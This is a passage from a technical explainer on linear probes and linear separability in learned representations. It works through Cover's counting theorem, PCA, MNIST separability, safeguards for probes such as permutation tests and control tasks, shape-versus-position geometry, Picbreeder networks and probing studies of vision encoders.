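Even an exact proof of separability may not be evidence about the concept, as the coin-toss labels showed. Thomas Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) gives the number of labellings of a set of points that a plane can separate. Cover credits several earlier proofs of this count, but it is now usually named after him.

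Take N points in general position in d dimensions, which here means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. In two dimensions, no three may lie on a line. Let L(N, d) be the number of ways to label the points "positive" or "negative" so that some plane separates the two classes. Cover's theorem, for planes with an offset b, is

L(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

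Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of N points and add another point. If some separating plane passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise the new point can take only one label. Forcing a plane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so L(N, d − 1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

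L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1).

For four points in a plane, this gives L(3, 2) + L(3, 1) = 8 + 6 = 14, the same number as for the XOR square.

Dividing L(N, d) by 2ᴺ, the total number of labellings, gives the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. For 1,000 randomly labelled images in 768 dimensions, separation fails only if 999 tosses produce at least 769 heads, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. In two dimensions, separation requires at most two heads, and lines can produce only 999,002 of the roughly 10³⁰¹ labellings.

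Planes separate exactly half of the labellings when N = 2(d + 1). There are then 2d + 1 coin tosses, which produce either at most d heads or at most d tails, never both, and these two outcomes are equally likely. Cover described this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight, which matches N = 2(d + 1) if b counts as a weight along with the d numbers in w.

For vectors of 768 numbers, planes can separate half of all possible labellings of 1,538 images. That share drops sharply from about 99.99% for 1,400 images to less than 0.01% for 1,700. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, warn that a classifier fitted to fewer than about 2d examples may do badly on new ones, because it would probably have found a separating plane whatever the labels were.

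Cover also asked whether the fitted examples determine the label of a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if one error-free plane puts it among the positives and another puts it among the negatives. The share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous is L(N, d − 1)/L(N, d). With 1,000 images in 768 dimensions, this share is indistinguishable from 1, and with 3,000 images it is still about 34%. The calculation treats all separable labellings as equally likely. As Cover says, it doesn't account for the fact that real categories tend to form clusters and training methods tend to put the plane midway between them. A probe that succeeds with few examples relies on both tendencies.

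Real feature vectors may not be in general position. The formula then gives only an upper limit, which *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states for any set of points. The result for two dimensions therefore holds for any 1,000 distinct points, but near-certain separation in 768 dimensions depends on how the vectors are spread. If they all lie in a flat 100-dimensional subspace, 100 replaces 768 in the formula, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) also describes.

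Curved data are harder to judge. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, divide a data set into pieces and show that capacity depends on the number of dimensions each piece spans. For planes through the origin, capacity is twice the smallest of these numbers. A piece can span many more dimensions than its own dimension. For example, the images of an object sliding along a rail form a one-dimensional curve in feature space, but if that curve bends through hundreds of dimensions, planes can separate its points in almost as many ways as they can separate scattered points.

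### Probing before and after a PCA reduction

Projecting onto fewer components lowers d in Cover's formula and leaves N unchanged. The effect for 1,000 images in general position, with components chosen without using the labels, is as follows.

| Components kept | Share of all labellings that a plane separates |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 10⁻²⁹⁵ |
| 50 | about 10⁻²¹⁶ |
| 450 | 0.1% |
| 499 | 50% |
| 550 | 99.9% |
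| 768 (no reduction) | all but about 10⁻⁶⁸ |

A perfect fit to these 1,000 images is therefore weak evidence that the concept is linearly separable in the full space, but strong evidence after a reduction to 50 components. The reduction cannot make the concept more separable, and it removes most of the planes that could fit arbitrary labels.

A projection can nevertheless raise accuracy on new images. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 3 units along one direction, and images vary around them with a standard deviation of 1 in all 768 directions. The best possible plane would classify 93% of new images correctly. A researcher with 50 labelled images per class instead classifies each new image by its position along the line through the two sample averages, with the threshold halfway between them. Chance differences between the samples add a small error to that line in every direction.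 Together these errors are larger than the real difference, so accuracy on new images is only about 76%.

Now suppose the researcher first runs PCA on a large pool of unlabelled images. The difference between the classes raises the variance along its direction to 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so that direction becomes the first component. Keeping ten components removes 758 sources of error and almost none of the signal, and the same rule now classifies about 93% of new images correctly. However, while some plane perfectly separates the 100 labelled images used for fitting in 768 dimensions, probably none does in ten, because the classes overlap.

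The gain depends on the concept having enough variance for PCA to keep it, and the third feature in the earlier example had too little. A researcher who has only the result after PCA cannot tell whether a failure comes from the encoder or from the discarded components, so it is worth fitting the probe to the full vectors too.

The penalty in an SVM or a logistic regression also limits overfitting, without removing any direction completely. Gao and colleagues tested logistic probes across six language models and six collections of text. Choosing the penalty's strength, λ, on separate validation examples instead of keeping it fixed raised accuracy, averaged over all layers, by 3.5 percentage points.

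### Are handwritten digits separable?

Whether data are linearly separable can depend greatly on exactly what is tested. One example is MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, which books and papers have described both as linearly separable and as not linearly separable. In *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, Hajnal (2025) used the linear program to resolve the disagreement. Hajnal used no encoder and represented each image as a list of 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. The tests were run on the 60,000 training images, on the 10,000 test images and on the two sets combined.

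In pairwise tests on the training set, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits were separable. The seven exceptions were 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9, mostly pairs that people might also confuse in careless handwriting. The digits 0, 1 and 6 were separable from every other digit. Adding the test images changed none of these results. In the test set alone, all 45 pairs were separable.

Separating one digit from all the others was harder. In the training set, no digit was linearly separable from the rest, not even 0, 1 or 6. One plane may separate the zeros from the ones and another the zeros from the twos, without any single plane doing both. In the test set, every digit except 5, 8 and 9 was linearly separable from the rest.

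Hajnal attributes the better results on the test set to its small size. Size does matter, because deleting images can make a set separable but never inseparable. The shapes of the digits must contribute too, since the smallest test pair, 5 and 6, contains 1,850 images of 784 numbers each, and by Cover's count a plane would separate fewer than one in ten billion random labellings of them.

Hajnal also concludes that, for the 38 separable pairs, one could in theory use the training images alone to find a plane that makes no errors on the test images. Such a plane exists because the combined training and test set is separable. But many other planes fit the training images equally well, and there is no way to tell from those images which plane will also make no errors on the test set.

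Each pairwise test took less than half a minute on an ordinary cloud processor, and each test of one digit against the rest took less than four minutes. For image sets of this size, the tests are fast enough that there is little reason to infer exact separability from an SVM with a large C instead.

### Safeguards for a probe

Held-out examples are the main protection against a plane that only fits its training data. Gao and colleagues used about 64% of their examples for training, 16% to choose λ and the best layer, and 20% for the final score. They also rescaled each feature using only the training examples. If researchers choose the layer by its test score, that score will partly reflect luck. The test set also needs to be large enough to give a precise score. For a probe with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 test images and about 1 point with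 1,000.

A high held-out score shows that something in the vectors predicts the label for images from the same source, but not what that something is. If every striped animal in the collection stands on grass, the classifier may be detecting grass, and the held-out images won't reveal this because they show grass too. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, can also raise the score if some are used for training and others are held out, because the classifier may have memorised them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that separation constrains a boundary only where there are data, so the positive side can include large regions with no examples of the concept.

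Accuracy can be misleading when the classes are unbalanced. If 95% of the images lack stripes, a rule that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Crabbé and van der Schaar use equal numbers of positives and negatives, so guessing scores 50%. Another option is to average the accuracies on the two classes. When positives are scarce, scikit-learn's SVM can apply a larger C to them, so that the classifier doesn't fit the larger class at the expense of the smaller one.

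Classes with equal numbers of images can still differ in other respects, such as background or brightness. A score on balanced classes can also mislead readers about how well a probe would perform in use. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of the positives and 95% of the negatives. In a collection where one image in a hundred has the concept, only about 16% of the images it flags will have it.

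A permutation test checks whether a score could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the images, repeats the whole procedure and records the held-out accuracy, typically hundreds or thousands of times. If k of B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so 999 shuffles can give a value as low as 0.001. Any choice that depended on the labels, such as picking the best of twelve layers, has to be repeated in every shuffled run. The accuracy has to come from held-out images because, with 1,000 images in 768 dimensions, real and shuffled labels would both give 100% accuracy on the images used for fitting.

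The test can reject only the hypothesis that labels and vectors are unrelated. With 1,000 balanced test images, an accuracy of 54% would beat about 99% of runs with shuffled labels, but such a probe is not very useful. A probe that detects grass instead of stripes would pass easily, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the grass too.

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise labels for individual words, which a held-out test can miss when the same words recur. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them for probes of language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned each distinct word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the categories in new sentences only by memorising each word's label. They subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one and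 called the difference selectivity. Linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on the real task. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

The same problem can arise with images. Suppose an encoder groups photographs of 100 dog breeds into 100 tight clusters, and the concept is "long-haired". In 768 dimensions, a plane can separate 100 cluster centres in general position however they are labelled. A probe could therefore classify new photographs of the same breeds correctly by learning which breeds count as long-haired, without any general feature for hair length. Assigning "yes" or "no" to each breed at random would expose this, because the probe would do almost as well on the random concept. High selectivity would make memorisation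 less likely, but the probe could still be using a cue that many long-haired breeds share, such as body size. Training the probe on some breeds and testing it on others checks more directly whether its rule extends to new breeds.

Fitting a probe repeatedly on different subsets of the data shows how much the result depends on the particular examples. For each layer, Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the training and validation examples. They measured the cosine between each pair of weight vectors, ignoring the sign, so 1 means the vectors lie along the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular. The median was 0.90 for probes with a chosen λ and 0.81 for those with a fixed one. Two probes can therefore have similar accuracy while their weight vectors point in noticeably different directions, which matters if a researcher wants to interpret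 w as the direction of the concept.

A more stable direction may be less accurate. In the same study, the difference between the class averages was more stable across refits, on average over layers, than the weights of the logistic probe with a chosen λ, but its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower. A stable direction may also represent the wrong concept. If grass accompanies stripes throughout the collection, every refit may recover the same direction for grass rather than stripes.

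## Why a left-right split is separable and a shape may not be

A linear probe can fail even with unlimited data and a well-chosen penalty, because there may be no plane in the feature space that separates the classes. Position and shape are examples. "In the left half" can describe a single pixel or a whole image whose object lies on the left. The two tests use different examples and features, and a shape such as a disc can be linearly separable in only one of them.

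### Pixels as examples

Suppose a square picture has coordinates x and y that both run from −1 to 1. Each example is one pixel with feature vector (x, y), and the concept is a region of the picture. The left half is separable because the score −x is positive for every pixel on the left and negative for every pixel on the right.

Now let the concept be a disc around the centre that covers half of the square. The square has an area of 4, so πr² = 2, which gives r² = 2/π ≈ 0.637 and r ≈ 0.798. No line separates the disc from the rest of the square, because the centre pixel is the midpoint between two opposite corners and so lies in the convex hull of the pixels outside the disc.

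To find the best vertical line, start with a rule that answers "disc" everywhere, which is right for 50% of the pixels. Then draw a line at x = t and answer "outside" to the right of it. This helps as long as the disc covers less than half of each column whose answer changes. The disc covers a share √(r² − x²) of the column at x, and this share falls to one half at

t = √(2/π − 1/4) ≈ 0.622.

The strip to the right of this line makes up 18.9% of the square. Pixels outside the disc account for 15.9 points of that, and pixels inside it for 3.0 points. The accuracy is therefore 50 + 15.9 − 3.0 = 62.9%. A horizontal line does equally well, and slanted lines do worse. The best diagonal reaches about 60%.

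In general, if two classes have equal size and each looks the same after half a turn around a common centre, no line can classify more than 75% of the points correctly. Every point on the side of the line away from the centre has a partner on the other side, so the far side contains at most half of each class. Whichever class the rule assigns to the far side, at most half of that class is classified correctly, and at best all of the other class is.

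Birchfield ran an experiment of this kind, with points that form a disc and a ring around it. The best of 2,000 random directions, each with 61 thresholds, classified 74.2% of the points correctly. After 2,000 passes through the data, logistic regression had an accuracy of only 50%, and its weights had shrunk almost to zero. In symmetric data, each point that pulls the weights one way is matched by one that pulls them the other way, so the loss is lowest at w = 0. A probe that scores at chance therefore doesn't prove that every plane would do no better.

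### One more feature

Now give each pixel a third number, x² + y², the square of its distance from the centre. The score

2/π − (x² + y²)

is above zero inside the disc and below zero outside it, so a plane classifies every pixel correctly (apart from any exactly on the circle). The third number lifts the flat square into a bowl, and a horizontal plane at height 2/π cuts off the bottom of the bowl, which is the disc.

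The extra dimension is not essential. *Linear separability and feature design*, a lecture by Fleuret on the same idea, replaces the two coordinates with the distance alone. Prediction improves even though the number of features falls from two to one. But distance alone cannot distinguish left from right, since pixels at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) have the same distance.

A network can also learn suitable features. Birchfield added a hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of x and y and replaces negative results with zero. The output was a linear classifier on those units. With one hidden unit, accuracy averaged 72.0% over five training runs, because a single unit followed by a threshold makes only one straight cut. Two units averaged 89.5%. Their two cuts can form a wedge, but its open end includes part of the ring. Three cuts can enclose the disc, and accuracy reached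 100% in one of the five runs with three units and in every run with four.

Replacing negative numbers with zero makes this possible. A layer that only computed weighted sums would leave the disc inseparable, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum of x and y.

A plot of the first two principal components is misleading for the three-feature version. Over the square, x and y each have a variance of 1/3, while x² + y² has a variance of 8/45, or about 0.18, and is uncorrelated with both. The first two components therefore span the x and y directions, and plotting them shows the original square with the disc in the middle. The third component, with 21% of the variance, separates the disc perfectly.

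### Whole images as examples

In the other setting, each example is an image, such as an 8 by 8 grid of black pixels with a single white dot. The feature vector lists the 64 pixel values, 63 zeros and a one, and there are 64 such images. A linear classifier can separate "dot on the left" from "dot on the right" by giving the 32 pixels in the left half a weight of −1 each and the 32 in the right half a weight of +1 each. An image with the dot on the left then scores −1, and one with the dot on the right scores +1.

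"Dot inside the central disc" is also linearly separable, with weights of +1 inside the disc and −1 outside. So is any other division of the 64 images, even a random one, because each pixel's weight affects only one image. A linear classifier can therefore separate the disc when the examples are images with 64 pixel values, although no line can when the examples are pixels with two coordinates.

A linear classifier can separate images of a dot on the left from images of a dot on the right using either the raw pixels or the dot's horizontal coordinate x, but only a classifier fitted to x extends to new positions. If the dot never appears at a certain pixel during fitting, an SVM or a penalised logistic regression leaves that pixel's weight at zero. An image with the dot there then gets a score equal to the intercept b, whichever side the dot is on. A classifier fitted to x applies the same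 weight to x at every position, including positions missing from the fitting data.

Larger objects reduce the problem because their images overlap. Consider a plus and an X, each made of five white pixels:

```
. # .        # . #
# # #        . # .
. # .        # . #
```

Each shape appears at all 64 positions of the grid, which gives 64 pluses and 64 Xs. To keep the arithmetic exact, the grid wraps around, so a shape that runs off the right edge continues on the left, and the same applies to the top and bottom edges.

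The weights of −1 and +1 still separate left from right, where "left" means that the shape's centre is in one of the four left columns. A plus well inside the left half scores −5. A plus centred in the column next to the boundary has one of its five pixels on the other side and scores −3. An X centred there has two pixels on the other side and scores −1. The scores on the right are the same with the sign reversed, so one plane classifies all 128 images correctly, regardless of shape.

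### Shapes that can appear anywhere

No plane separates the pluses from the Xs in those same 128 images. Each pixel is white in exactly five of the 64 pluses, once for each part of the shape that can land on it, so the average plus image is a uniform grey of value 5/64. The same count holds for the Xs, so both sets have the same average image, which lies in both convex hulls.

The scores lead to the same contradiction. Adding up w·x + b over all the pluses gives

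5(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆₄) + 64b,

and adding it up over all the Xs gives the same number. A separating plane would make the total positive for one class and negative for the other.

The wrap-around simplifies the count, but the result doesn't depend on it. Five pluses, one centred on each pixel of an X, add up to exactly the same picture as five Xs, one centred on each pixel of a plus. This is because each unit of brightness in either sum comes from pairing one pixel of the plus with one pixel of the X. All ten images fit in a 5 by 5 block, so a grid without wrap-around has the same problem if both shapes can be centred on every pixel of a 3 by 3 area.

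The argument works for any two shapes that have the same number of white pixels and can appear in enough places. If one shape had six white pixels and the other five, total brightness would separate them. If the centre never moved, a single corner pixel would be enough to separate an X from a plus.

Some planes still do better than chance. One such plane gives the grid's pixels weights of +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, so that pluses score 3 or −3 depending on their position, and Xs score 5 or −5. The rule "plus if the score is above −4" classifies all the pluses and half of the Xs correctly, or 75% of the images. An SVM or a penalised logistic regression fitted to all 128 images would not produce this rule. Shifting every image by one pixel leaves the set unchanged, so the best weights must be the same at every pixel, and every image then gets the same score.

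When a plane is fitted to only some of the images, held-out accuracy can easily fall below 50% even if training accuracy is perfect. If the plane separates 32 of the pluses from 32 of the Xs, the training pluses have a higher total score than the training Xs. Since the totals over all the images are equal, the held-out pluses must have a lower total than the held-out Xs, by the same amount.

Before modern image encoders existed, Minsky and Papert (1967) set out in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* to classify geometrical properties by the type of computation needed to detect them.

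### Matching a template at every position

The two shapes become separable after a small computation that places a plus-shaped template at every position on the grid, counts the white pixels under it, and keeps only the largest count. For a plus, the largest count is 5, when the template lies exactly over the shape. For an X, it is 3, for example when the template is centred one pixel to the side of the X's centre and covers that centre and two corners. A threshold of 4 on this count classifies all 128 images correctly.

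Separating the shapes depends on taking the maximum of the 64 counts, which a weighted sum of pixels cannot compute. The matching alone would not be enough, because each count is a weighted sum of pixels, so a plane in the space of counts would also be a plane in the space of pixels. Adding up all the counts doesn't help either, because the total is 25 for both shapes.

A convolutional network contains both steps, with learned filters as templates. An average can replace the maximum if a ReLU unit first subtracts 4 from each count and replaces negative results with zero. A plus then leaves a single 1, and an X leaves only zeros. Averaging over the grid, as ResNet-50 does after its last layer, gives 1/64 for a plus and 0 for an X.

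The maximum also discards position. Every plus gives 5 and every X gives 3, wherever the shape is, so the left-right split is no longer separable. Because taking the maximum makes shape separable but position inseparable, a claim that either concept is linearly separable has to name the representation. A network that has to report both shape and position could take separate maxima over the left and right halves, or keep some of the original pixel values alongside the new feature.

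Whether the new feature works also depends on the set of images. If one of the Xs were twice as bright, its best match would rise from 3 to 6, above that of a plus, and the threshold would classify it as a plus. Dividing each image by its total brightness would fix this, but it adds another nonlinear step.

### What the components show for dots and shapes

PCA cannot rank directions for the 64 dot images because, after centring, the images are equally far from one another and vary equally in all 63 available directions. The 63 non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so each component explains 1/63 of the variance, or 1.6%. A program still returns a first and a second component, but rounding errors or details of its algorithm determine which. The left-right weights, scaled to length 1, would be a valid first component and would split the left and right images perfectly in the plot. The weights for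 any other division into two halves would be equally valid. A randomly oriented pair of components captures on average only 3% of the left-right direction, so the plot would probably not show the split, even though a plane separates the left images from the right ones.

The leading components of the plus and X images are waves of brightness, because translating all the images leaves the set unchanged. The first four components tie at 5.8% of the variance each. Two of them are a wave running across the grid from left to right, in two phases, and the other two are the same wave running from top to bottom.

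In a plot of the two left-to-right waves, the 128 images fall on 16 points, which form two rings of eight. All the pluses lie on a ring with a radius of 0.78 and all the Xs on a ring with a radius of 0.68. The angle of a point gives the column of the shape's centre, so a straight line through the middle separates left from right. Only a closed curve between the rings can separate the pluses from the Xs. As with the disc in the square, a threshold on the squared distance from the origin would do the same.

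This plot is a favourable choice. The four components have equal variance, so a program may mix the waves, which would blur the rings. Both class averages equal the overall average that PCA subtracts, so both fall on the origin in every component plot. The difference between them is zero in every direction, and Fisher's discriminant, which relies on that difference, gives no separating direction.

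### Networks that paint a picture from coordinates

In some real networks, such as those from Picbreeder, each example is a pixel. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its coordinates. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and connections between generations.

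Besides x and y, the networks receive a constant and the pixel's distance d from the centre, so a centred disc is already separable at the input. Hidden units can apply functions such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian of x has the same value at x and −x, so one such unit can introduce left-right symmetry.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, with networks trained to draw the same pictures. They converted each evolved network to an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it on all 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 picture. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce an error. After 100,000 steps, the trained skull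 looked the same as the evolved one.

Because the input is just a position, the researchers could draw every hidden unit's activation as a picture. In the evolved skull network, these maps were symmetric from an early layer onwards, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network's maps were an irregular patchwork with fine detail unrelated to the skull, and symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers. For the apple, the evolved network had separate units for the stem, body and background, while the SGD network mixed them. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved networks' representations unified and factored, and the SGD networks' representations fractured and entangled.

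Disorder in the individual maps doesn't rule out linear separability. The output values come from weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so the SGD network produces a clean skull from a weighted sum of messy maps. If the output unit applies an increasing function to its sum, a plane in the last hidden layer separates the pixels above any given output value from those below it. The same holds for the evolved network, so testing for this kind of separability could not distinguish the two networks.

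An orderly representation can also make a concept inseparable. If every map in a layer were perfectly symmetric, the pixels at (x, y) and (−x, y) would have identical feature vectors, and no classifier could tell left from right using that layer. But the skull is not perfectly symmetric, and the converted networks copy some early values forward unchanged, possibly including x. Still, a left-right probe might do worse on an evolved network because that network reuses one computation for both sides.

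The SGD networks might contain orderly features that don't line up with individual units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues ran PCA on each layer of the trained skull network, using pixels as the examples, and drew each component as a picture. The pictures looked slightly more organised than the original maps but much less orderly than the evolved network's.

PCA is a limited test of whether a concept is linearly separable. Keeping all the components only rotates the feature space, so every separable concept stays separable. PCA also orders the components by variance, which favours large regions. A map that is 1 inside a region and 0 elsewhere has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the region's share of the picture. The variance is 0.25 for half the picture but only about 0.02 for an eye that covers 2% of it, so an eye could easily be spread over several minor components.

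Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that PCA is one of many possible rotations, so they also changed a layer's weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on how the feature space is described. The evolved skull changed in recognisable ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained one became distorted. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the PCA pictures, but the researchers judged the results by eye and compared only a few pictures.

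### Regularised and pruned versions

Later work has tried to obtain orderly maps without evolution. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw the butterfly while penalising hidden activations that a second network, an autoencoder, could not compress. An autoencoder squeezes its input into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. One version compressed each unit's entire map to two numbers, and another compressed a whole layer's activations at one pixel to four.

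In successful runs, both versions produced more symmetric maps than ordinary training, though even the ordinary network had some symmetric units. Compressing whole maps led to many near-duplicates, while compressing layers led to many units that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network. The outcome varied with the random starting weights and training settings, and some penalised networks drew the whole butterfly poorly.

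Like PCA, the layer version favours feature vectors that a few numbers can describe. But the autoencoder is nonlinear, so those vectors may lie on a curved surface that still extends along many principal components. Compression also doesn't guarantee linear separability. Two numbers, x and y, describe every pixel of the square, but no straight line separates the disc from the rest.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) deleted one of two units at random when both were in the same layer and had very similar maps. They then retrained the network and repeated the process. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left maps with clearer vertical symmetry. Pruning to the same size by other methods did not have this effect.

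To measure the difference, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of non-zero weights for which the model said yes. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three Picbreeder pictures, while pruning by similarity scored above zero on each. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell in shallower and deeper networks. The score is a rough measure because it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture.

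The clearest numerical test is to continue training on only part of a picture and see what happens. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with y = |x|. A network built by hand can compute |x| once and multiply it by a slope. Training it on a slightly different slope for positive x changes the negative side in the same way, and training it back restores both sides. A network that represents the two sides separately has no shared slope linking them.

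Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a variation and back again on one part of the input, then measured the error on the part left out. Networks with unified representations, whether hand-built or from Picbreeder, kept the original pattern much better than SGD networks. Training new networks to reproduce these representations also reduced forgetting. But a new pattern that didn't fit the existing symmetry, or whose slope was too far from the current one, could still break the representation.

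No published study appears to have fitted a linear classifier to the hidden layers of these networks. The square, disc, plus and X therefore illustrate the geometry and are not measurements of Picbreeder networks. A direct test would be simple, since each picture supplies 65,536 labelled examples for any region a researcher outlines. It would need to hold out whole blocks of the picture, because neighbouring pixels are often near-duplicates.

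## What linear probes find in trained image encoders, and whether the models act on it

Researchers have fitted linear probes to many trained image encoders and found some concepts much easier to read than others. Many of these encoders are now part of vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Researchers can also compare what a probe reads from such a model's features with the model's answer, and the two often differ.

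### Street scenes that differ in one respect

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that are identical except for one concept. They did this to exclude misleading cues, such as grass behind every striped animal. They covered presence, count, spatial relation and orientation, with two kinds of scene for each, and placed the object between 5 and 50 metres from the camera. For each answer and distance, they used 400 images for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The test images came from a simulated town absent from the training images.

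The researchers probed six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, two of which are versions of the same model. In each model, a vision encoder produces patch vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them with the question. The researchers averaged the patch vectors before fitting a probe. In the language model, they also used the vector of the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word), from which the model computes its reply.

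The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models at the shortest distance, in per cent. The language-model probes in the table use only the last token.

| Question | Chance | Probe, last encoder layer | Probe, last language-model layer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
| Is there a traffic barrel? | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
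| How many pedestrians (0–4)? | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
| How many barrels (0–4)? | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

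An object's presence was the easiest concept for the probes to detect. For objects up to 20 metres away, accuracy rose from chance in the encoder's first layers to close to perfect by its middle or late layers. Accuracy was lower at longer distances, where objects look tiny. At 30 metres, a barrel covers about 34 × 43 pixels of a 1,920 × 1,080 image. Accuracy for distant objects rose again in the middle layers of the language model, perhaps because those layers also process the question.

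Probes could decode count from the encoder, but less accurately. Barrels were easier to count than pedestrians, probably because they stand in a neat row while pedestrians can overlap. Accuracy again improved in the language model. In Ovis2.5, with pedestrians at 10 metres, it rose from about 74% to 90% between layers 12 and 16.

Averaging the patch vectors partly explains the low encoder scores for the truck's blinkers. Suppose one patch vector encodes a lit blinker and another an unlit one, and neither encodes its position. Swapping the two patches leaves the average unchanged, so no probe on the average can distinguish left from right. The researchers therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two averages into one vector. At 5 metres, probes on this vector identified the lit blinker about 93% of the time in Ovis2.5 and 87% in Qwen3-VL.

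Theodoridis and colleagues call a concept explicitly encoded if a probe can read it from the plain average, and implicitly encoded if a probe can read it only when some of the spatial layout is kept. The blinker was implicit in the encoder and became explicit in the language model. There, probe accuracy on short-distance images rose from roughly 55% to 95% within one or two middle layers. The pedestrian's side of the road was already partly explicit in the encoder, and at short distances a probe could read it almost perfectly from the two-part vector.

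The language model never turned orientation into an explicit feature. At 5 metres, the two-part vector gave some information about which way a pedestrian was walking, and more about a bicycle's orientation, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. For bicycles 20 metres away or more, even the two-part vector gave accuracy close to chance.

Each two-answer test used only 100 images, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little. The simulator also produces simpler textures than a camera. On real street photographs, the same probes correctly identified whether a pedestrian was present in 82–98% of 168 images, and counted pedestrians correctly in 62–90% of 52. The researchers had no comparable photographs for blinkers or sides of the road. They also did not try nonlinear probes, so orientation may be encoded in a form their method could not detect.

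### Finger angles, ages and head poses

Many visual properties vary by degree, and a linear probe for one of these is a regression that predicts the property's value as w·x + b. Shkolnikov (2026) trained such probes on fourteen models to predict how far each of a hand's five fingers was bent. The best probe, on SigLIP 2, was trained on 6,400 photographs and had an average error of 6.1° on 1,600 others.

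That probe explained about 56% of the variance in the angles, so the standard deviation of its errors was about two thirds (√0.44) that of the angles. If the errors and the angles have similarly shaped distributions, guessing the average angle for every hand would give an error of about 9°. The probe therefore recovers real information about the fingers, but its 6.1° error makes it look more precise than it is.

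SigLIP 2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT each explained 55–56% of the variance. A transformer trained only to predict ImageNet category labels explained 38%, and a convolutional network trained the same way explained 41%, so the training method seems to matter more here than the architecture.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call an encoder rankable for a property such as age if there is a direction v, the rank axis, for which v·x puts the images in the right order, where x is an image's embedding. This is a weaker requirement than predicting the exact value. A perfect rank axis makes every threshold linearly separable, with parallel separating planes for thresholds such as "over 30" and "over 60". But separability at every threshold does not guarantee a perfect rank axis. If four ages sit at the corners of a square, in order around it, a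 line can separate younger from older at every threshold, but no single direction ranks all four.

They fitted the axis by linear regression and measured the rank correlation (1 is perfect order, 0 is no relation) on held-out images. They tested seven encoders on nine datasets. For age in one set of face photographs, the average correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.27 for the same encoders with untrained weights. A small nonlinear network on the frozen features reached 0.88, and retraining the whole encoder reached 0.91. So a single direction captured nearly all the information about age order that the nonlinear network could find. The pattern was similar for crowd size, image aesthetics and the decade of a photograph.

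For head pose, linear probes reached an average correlation of 0.80 on pitch (the angle of a nod), but only 0.43 on yaw (the turn to the left or right) and 0.22 on roll (the tilt towards a shoulder). Nonlinear probes did somewhat better on yaw and roll, at 0.60 and 0.33, and retrained encoders did much better, at 0.97 and 0.86. Results also varied by encoder. DINOv2 reached 0.80 on yaw and 0.51 on roll, while the best CLIP models reached 0.44 and 0.09. CLIP models did better than DINOv2 on age.

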